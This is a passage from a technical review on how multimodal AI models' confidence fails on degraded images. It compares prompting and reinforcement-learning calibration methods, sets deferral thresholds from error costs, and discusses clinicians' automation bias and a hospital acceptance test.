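Another way to correct confidence is to change the prompt. Xuan and colleagues designed a two-turn prompt to address the misreading problem. In the first turn, the model describes the image in detail and rates its confidence in the description. In the second, it does the task and gives a final confidence that takes the first rating into account.

The tests used IsoBench and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The comparison methods included self-reflection, which asks the model for its confidence in a second turn, after it has answered.

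| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, single turn | 47.7% | 0.467 |
| 7B, self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.436 |
| 7B, image first | 49.2% | 0.424 |
| 72B, single turn | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| 72B, self-reflection | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| 72B, image first | 57.0% | 0.365 |

Part of the improvement comes from better answers. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, the larger model's mean confidence fell from about 97% to 93.5%, which accounts for only about half of its 6.6-point fall in ECE. It was still right only 57% of the time. All the images were clear, so the study does not show whether the first rating would be lower for a blurred image.

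Du and colleagues' medical method questions the model more aggressively. The first prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level, and warns that the model will be punished for a confident error. The second prompt says that the answer seems wrong. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, then uses the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the model's reply to the second prompt to produce a new confidence level.

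In an example from Du and colleagues, a model is fully confident that a chest CT scan shows a liver. When challenged, it apologises and describes the image as a chest CT scan, and a second model lowers the confidence score from 10 to 7 out of 10. Du and colleagues call this well calibrated, but 7 is still a high score for an answer that the first model has just backed away from.

They tested the method on 1,179 closed questions from three medical datasets.

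| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 44.3% | 26.2% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.7% | 18.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Molmo | 27.7% | 19.8% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 25.6% | 14.5% | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The method reduced ECE by about 40% on average, but AUROC stayed close to chance for most of the models. It therefore mainly lowers confidence in all answers, without showing doctors which ones to check. This may be partly because a challenge can also lower a model's confidence in its right answers. Ding and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 withdrew every answer when they challenged it in almost the same words.

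By itself, the punishment warning lowered LLaVA-Med's ECE by less than two points and slightly raised it for the other three models. Du and colleagues did not test degraded images, where the method has a weakness because Llama never receives the scan. If the first model misreads a noisy image and justifies its answer fluently, Llama has no way to detect the mistake.

### Rewarding a drop in confidence

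Three research groups have tried to correct confidence during training, all with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The methods differ mainly in how confidence affects the reward.

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), reward a model for being less confident when noise covers the important parts of an image. In addition to the usual reward for a right answer, they add

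α tanh(β ΔC) + (2a − 1) C

Here ΔC is confidence on the clean image minus confidence on the noisy one, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α and β are constants. The C in the second term is the rescaled confidence on the clean image. The first term grows as noise lowers the model's confidence. The second term rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones.

The second term pushes confidence to the extremes instead of teaching the model to give accurate probabilities. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the term averages 0.2 × C, which is highest at full confidence. If the chance is 40%, the average is highest at zero confidence. The reward can still teach a model to separate likely from unlikely answers.

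Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions and measured its calibration on Math-Vision, a set of competition problems. They derived the confidence signal from token probabilities.

| Images | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Noise | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Occlusion | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Changed viewpoint | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Mosaic | 65.4% | 63.1% |

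After training, confidence was more sensitive to the image. On the study's scale, noise lowered confidence by 0.32 before training and by 1.39 after. The effect carried over to occlusion, changed viewpoint and mosaic, which differ from the noise used in training, but the study did not compare levels of severity. But ECE fell by only 0.8 to 2.4 points and stayed above 62% everywhere. The extra error that damage caused stayed about the same for noise and mosaic, and grew for occlusion and changed viewpoint.

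The training raised overall accuracy on Math-Vision from 23.0% to 26.4%. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 34.2% on multiple-choice questions but fell from 24.2% to 18.5% on open questions. The paper's headline gain of 8.8% also depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which critiques and votes on the answers during testing.

Cui and colleagues' method, Ranking-Aware Calibration, rewards the correct order of confidences. Alongside the required drop between clean and corrupted images, it compares right and wrong answers to the same question and applies a penalty of

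max(0, 0.05 − (confidence in right answer − confidence in wrong answer))

The penalty disappears once confidence in the right answer is 5 points higher than confidence in the wrong one. Neither rule compares confidence with accuracy. A model could satisfy both rules while being right only 40% of the time if it gave 95% confidence to right answers and 90% to wrong ones, and slightly less to each on corrupted images.

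Researchers trained three models and compared each with a version trained only to get answers right. The severe images come from the three highest of five severity levels.

| Model and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe | ECE, clean | ECE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B, correctness only | 43.7% | 43.6% | 0.354 | 0.364 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, ranking-aware | 55.2% | 53.3% | 0.303 | 0.320 |
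| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctness only | 52.7% | 50.0% | 0.319 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ranking-aware | 59.0% | 56.8% | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctness only | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranking-aware | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 |

ECE fell by 3 to 5 points for every model. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence, which for the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about 91% on clean images and 92% on severely degraded ones. The other two models' estimates also change by less than a point. The method was meant to teach models to become less confident as images got worse, but if these estimates are right, their confidence still hardly fell. Of the two models whose ECE improved less on clean images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's improvement would be explained entirely by more right answers, and only the 7B model became less confident overall. Cui and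 colleagues could settle this by publishing mean confidence at each level of degradation.

The test of unfamiliar damage was also limited. The two highest severity levels did not occur in training, but all eight types of corruption did. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points even on severe images, so the results don't show how the models would behave if accuracy collapsed. Versions of the 7B model trained only at the third severity level or above had worse calibration at every test severity, so training on heavier damage is not an easy solution.

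*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) applies a similar ordering rule without retraining the model. The paper trains a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal states, and to give a higher estimate for the real image than for a blacked-out one.

### Scoring seeing and reasoning separately

VL-Calibration asks the model for two scores, a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

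Φ = 2vr / (v + r)

This stays close to the lower score. If a model is 90% sure of its reasoning but only 20% sure of what it saw, the combined confidence is 33%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%. Apart from a small adjustment to how training treats individual words, the reward is

a − 2(Φ − a)² − 0.4(v − s)²

Unlike the other two methods' rewards, the squared error in the middle term favors confidence that matches the chance of being right. If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected value of (Φ − a)² is (Φ − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when Φ equals q, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest reward at 60% confidence.

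The last term needs a target for visual confidence, but the training data do not record whether the model saw each image correctly. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate a visual certainty s, which is high when covering 80% of the image greatly changes the model's word probabilities and the model was sure of each word when it described the full image. They rescale s within each batch of training examples, so it measures how certain a description is relative to others in the batch, but not how often descriptions are right.

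The method produced the largest improvements of the three. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, it cut Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 72.7%. For the 8B version, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and accuracy rose from 61.0% to 76.1%. The paper's text gives the 8B model's starting ECE as 0.204, but its per-benchmark results average 0.401. The method also worked on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and on InternVL3.5-4B.

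Separating the two scores contributed little of the gain. RLCR, an earlier method that trains one overall confidence with the same kind of squared error, had already lowered the 4B model's ECE to 0.167 and raised its accuracy to 70.4%. Asking for two scores without the visual target gave an ECE of 0.164, and adding the visual target and the adjustment to individual words lowered it to 0.098.

Discrimination also improved, with average AUROC rising from 0.52 to 0.76 in the 4B model, whereas Kim and Moon's training had mainly corrected the overall level of confidence. Some overconfidence remained on hard questions such as those in MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The 4B model's ECE on that set was still 0.335.

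Xiao and colleagues tested their models with the images removed, but not with images degraded to different severities. Without images, the trained 4B model's confidence fell from 83% to 22%, compared with 53% for RLCR and 70% for the original model. That is a large improvement in the extreme case, but a missing image is easier to recognise than a chart with one blurred digit.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) raises a further doubt about what the visual score measures. It varied parts of the model's written analysis and checked whether the distribution of its confidence scores changed. Visual confidence stayed almost the same in 64% to 73% of cases in the original Qwen3-VL-8B, and in 70% to 79% after VL-Calibration training. The score seems to depend little on what the model wrote about the image, though it may still follow the image directly. If it does, a low visual score would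 be a useful warning, but not evidence that the model had found a mistake in its own description.

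## Deciding whether confidence can be relied on when errors are costly

A hospital that uses a multimodal model has to decide which answers its staff should check, even if the model's confidence is imperfect. The simplest rule is to accept answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and send the rest to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors cause and how much effort reviews take. It protects patients only if a given confidence corresponds to roughly the same chance of error on every image.

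### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose an undetected error costs E, a human review costs R, and reviewers always find the right answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)E on average. Reviewing it is cheaper when

p < 1 − R/E

If a review costs £10 and an error costs £50, skipping review is worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.80. If an error costs £10,000, as a missed cancer easily might, the threshold rises to 0.999. Most confidence signals are too coarse to apply a threshold that high. A model that states whole percentages cannot express 99.9%, and a confidence score based on the share of ten votes moves in steps of 10 percentage points.

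Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share h of cases wrong, a review costs R + hE and the threshold drops to

1 − h − R/E

With the first set of costs and reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, the confidence threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Degraded images probably raise the reviewers' error rate, h, as well. When nobody can read an image, taking a new one is more useful than any review.

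The formula requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the system only has the model's confidence. Recalibration on past cases can convert confidence into that probability, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* with eight open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters, using questions about medical images. When they measured confidence from repeated answers, all eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. For the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy, cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

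The error-detection AUROC did not change, because the recalibration curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Recalibration therefore helps a hospital set its threshold but not find more errors. It may also show that the threshold is impractical. If a model is right 60% of the time and its recalibrated confidence stays close to 0.60, a threshold of 0.80 defers nearly every answer. Byun and colleagues improved the order by adding a separate estimate of whether each answer was grounded in the image, which raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points.

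They fitted and tested their curves on questions from the same pool, which is the most favourable case. A threshold set on clean images offers no guarantee on degraded ones, because the same confidence can then go with a much lower accuracy, as happened with the overexposed photographs in *Bigger or Cheaper?*

### An illustrative case with 1,000 images

This example is invented, but its accuracy figures come from Ferdous's darkened photographs of food. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, of which 100 are very dark. The model is right on 99% of the other 900 and on 22% of the dark ones, and its confidence is always 0.87. It makes 87 errors, 78 of them on the dark images.

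If a review costs £10 and an error costs £50, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer is 0.80. Every answer passes, so all 87 errors remain. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would send every image for review. A simple brightness check that sends dark images for review before the model answers does far better.

| Rule | Images reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold of 0.80 | 0 | 87 | £4,350 |
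| Confidence threshold of 0.90 | 1,000 | 0 | £10,000 |
| Review 100 images at random | 100 | About 78 | About £4,900 |
| Brightness check | 100 | 9 | £1,450 |

The table's figures hold only if reviewers make no mistakes. The random review takes as much staff time as the brightness check but removes only about 9 errors, because the model already gets most of the randomly selected images right.

An audit of average calibration would miss the problem. Over all 1,000 images, the model is right 91.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 87%, so it looks slightly underconfident, and an auditor might even recommend raising its confidence. The auditor would have to score dark and ordinary images separately to find that the model is wrong on 78% of the dark ones, which make up a tenth of the set.

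### The limits of an image-quality check

Ferdous recommends this arrangement for small models that may receive badly underexposed photographs, with an explicit quality check before the model instead of a confidence threshold after it. But a check can only find the faults its designers thought of. Suppose another 100 of the images had severe glare, and the same model was right on 87% of them. A check only for darkness would let them through, and the number of remaining errors would rise from 9 to 21.

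Designers can add checks for excessive brightness, blur and noise, but some causes of error leave no visible fault. A sharp photograph of 40 objects would pass all these checks, yet Kim and Moon found that crowded scenes lowered accuracy more than the models' confidence indicated. A clear scan filed under the wrong patient's name would also pass.

A check also rejects some good images. In the example, each dark image it catches costs £10 to review and prevents an average loss of £39, a gain of £29. Each good image it rejects also costs £10 but prevents an average loss of only 50p. The check could reject about 305 of the 900 good images before it cost more than having no check. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were dark, the limit would be about 30 good images, or 3%. A clinic with excellent equipment therefore needs a check with a lower false rejection rate than a clinic with old scanners does.

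The limits must also suit the type of image. Much of a CT slice is normally black, so a brightness limit set for photographs would reject good scans. The check can also miss faults. If it caught only 60 of the 100 dark images, about 40 errors would remain.

### Whether models notice unreadable medical images

If a model reliably flagged poor images, users would not need a separate list of faults. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models flag poor images and how well they detect disease. They used brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. For each type, they took 100 normal and 100 diseased images and added five kinds of artefact: noise, motion, uneven intensity, cropping and rotation. Weak artefacts left the image interpretable, and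 strong ones were meant to make it impossible to classify reliably.

The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the medical model MedGemma. The abstract gives these averages:

| Image type | Accuracy on original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
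| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

The changes in accuracy are relative to the starting accuracy, so the 10.5% fall on chest X-rays is only about 6 percentage points. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since guessing would score 50%. Some individual losses were much larger. For example, weak noise cut the accuracy of the biomedical network BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%.

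Cheng and colleagues counted refusals and complaints about image quality as wrong answers, which penalises caution. They suggest this is why GPT-4o did worse on chest X-rays when they asked it to reason step by step, since it then refused more often. This scoring may also explain why uneven image intensity seemed to improve GPT-4o's detection of brain tumours, since some models answered more questions about damaged images than about undamaged ones.

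The low warning rates are the more serious result for deferral, but some missed warnings matter more than others. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise and none of the strongly rotated ones. A doctor can still read a rotated scan, so the missing warning does little harm. Failing to flag motion artefacts is more worrying. On MRI scans with strong motion artefacts, the same version flagged 82.5% and GPT-4o only 23.0%.

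The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of severely distorted MRI scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt allowed only a category such as "normal" or "diseased". The paper describes the distortion behind the 62.9% figure as motion in one place and noise in another. Hospital software often needs short answers in a fixed format, so the format should include a category for unreadable images.

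When MedGemma reasoned step by step about chest X-rays, its reasoning contradicted its diagnosis on 20.4% of the original images and 42.7% of the images degraded by weak motion. Software that reads only the diagnosis would miss these contradictions, which could warn users that the diagnosis may be unreliable.

The researchers also tested real retinal photographs of varying quality. MedGemma flagged 78 of the 100 ungradable photographs, more than any other model. But its accuracy on photographs with milder faults fell by 41% of its starting value, the largest drop in the test. A model that flags most ungradable images can therefore still misread moderately poor ones that it does not flag.

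All the general-purpose models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may give more warnings. The study did not measure confidence, so it cannot show whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors that the warnings missed. Cheng and colleagues propose adding a quality-assessment module before the diagnosis.

### How clinicians act on wrong advice

Deferral relies on the person who receives a case to correct the model's mistake. Several experiments show that seeing a wrong suggestion makes this less likely, an effect known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

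| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare mammograms that had correct AI suggestions with others that had incorrect ones and may also have been harder to read. They do not compare readings with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the results cannot be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated.

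Other experiments found an effect in the same direction, though its size varies. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured readers of radiographs before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on another study, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancers.

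False alarms can mislead readers as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

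But clinicians do not always follow the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was right kept it in 85.6% of cases when the AI disagreed. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10.0% of the time, so they avoided most of the AI's errors partly by ignoring it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) likewise found only a marginal difference in accuracy between clinicians who saw wrong AI predictions and those who saw none.

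Seeing advice may influence physicians more than knowing who gave it. *Do as AI say* reports that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or from another person. A second human reader who sees the first reader's opinion could be misled in the same way.

### Whether a displayed confidence helps

Showing clinicians the model's confidence should warn them about doubtful cases. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, studied what happens when the warning is correct. Eight pathologists each examined 115 slides of throat biopsies twice, once with an AI classifier and once without, at least two weeks apart. The classifier showed them its diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" confidence label, and a map of the areas that influenced the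 result.

With AI assistance, sensitivity for invasive carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, or about 35 missed cancers instead of 54 over 312 readings of carcinoma slides. But in 19 of the 35 misses, the AI had also been wrong. All 19 came from six slides, each with a low confidence score. These slides had crushed tissue, cuts at a misleading angle, or an unusual form of the disease.

Here the confidence signal worked, but some pathologists did not act on it. In five readings, the pathologist found the cancer without the AI and missed it with the AI. Less experienced pathologists accepted much milder diagnoses from the classifier, while the specialists' errors were less severe. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence cases. A stronger safeguard would send these cases automatically to a second pathologist, who would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.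 The experiment did not test showing the AI's diagnosis without a confidence score, so we cannot tell how many errors the display prevented.

A low confidence score does affect behaviour on average. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images, first with AI diagnoses alone and then with probabilities as well. Scores below 90% lowered clinicians' trust in the AI by 0.16 points and their agreement with its diagnoses by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with no score. Clinicians also took longer over these cases. Higher scores did not significantly change trust or agreement.

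All participants completed the conditions in the same order, and the later conditions also marked the suspected tumour, so practice or the extra information could explain part of the change. Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy. This result is doubtful because the fall of 1.5 points is reported as significant while a fall of 8.7 points under low confidence is not, which suggests that the two p-values may be swapped.

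Showing users a model's uncertainty can also increase their trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Faster review is useful if the uncertainty map marks the real errors, but if degraded scans make the AI confidently wrong, the map would lead physicians to move on too quickly.

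Experience also helps people resist wrong numerical advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates. Advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about one-eleventh those of early-stage residents. A hospital that assigns deferred cases to its most junior staff therefore loses much of the protection that deferral should provide.

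In the illustrative example, suppose the brightness check defers the 100 dark images, but reviewers see the model's answer first. If they correct only 45.5% of its mistakes, the rate among the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, more than 40 of the 78 errors remain. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a diagnosis avoids this with little downside, especially when the model was close to guessing.

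### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI. Article 14 will require oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 15 will require appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers will have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

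Neither article mentions calibration or sets a numerical limit on errors. A badly exposed scan could reasonably count as a fault in the system's surroundings, so providers may need to test accuracy on such scans. But the wording does not require them to show that confidence falls when accuracy does. A hospital that wants this evidence will have to request it in its own purchasing terms.

### An acceptance test

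A hospital can use a model's confidence to add extra reviews or to skip reviews it would normally do. Adding reviews is safer because a missed warning leaves the hospital no worse off than it would be without the warnings, provided staff do not become less careful with cases that have none. Skipping a review removes the last chance to catch an error, so it requires much stronger evidence that the model's confidence is reliable.

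The following test applies to one model, one prompt and one clinical task. Changing any of them means repeating it.

| Evidence to demand | Result that should rule out waiving review |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence on the hospital's own images, including real poor ones, separately for each fault and severity | Accuracy falls clearly, but the share of answers deferred hardly changes |
| Error rate among accepted answers, at a threshold fixed in advance | In any expected condition, the upper confidence limit is above R/E |
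| Error-detection AUROC within each condition, with its interval | The interval includes 0.5 while accepted answers still contain too many errors |
| The quality check's misses and false rejections on new images, including a fault left out of its design | The unlisted fault passes the check and the confidence threshold, and accuracy is low |
| A trial in which clinicians review degraded images with some deliberately wrong AI answers | Clinicians miss more serious errors than they do without the AI |

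A model that fails only the second line may still be useful for triggering reviews. If its AUROC is also near 0.5, staff should not use its confidence even to choose which cases to look at first.

If an undetected error costs 100 times as much as a review, the error rate among accepted answers has to be below 1%. Showing this with 95% statistical confidence takes about 300 accepted answers if none are wrong, or about 475 if one is. To test all 18 types of damage at both severity levels used by Liu and colleagues, a hospital would need at least 10,800 accepted answers, 300 for each combination. It can reduce the total by testing only the faults its equipment produces, and by sending images with rare faults to a person without testing them.

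After approval, staff should keep checking a random sample of accepted answers, because no other part of the test can catch a fault that nobody listed. In the illustrative case, a random audit of 50 of the 1,000 accepted answers would find about four errors, compared with about one error in every two audits if accuracy were 99% throughout. Staff who checked the images behind the errors would see that about nine in ten were dark, and could add the brightness check.
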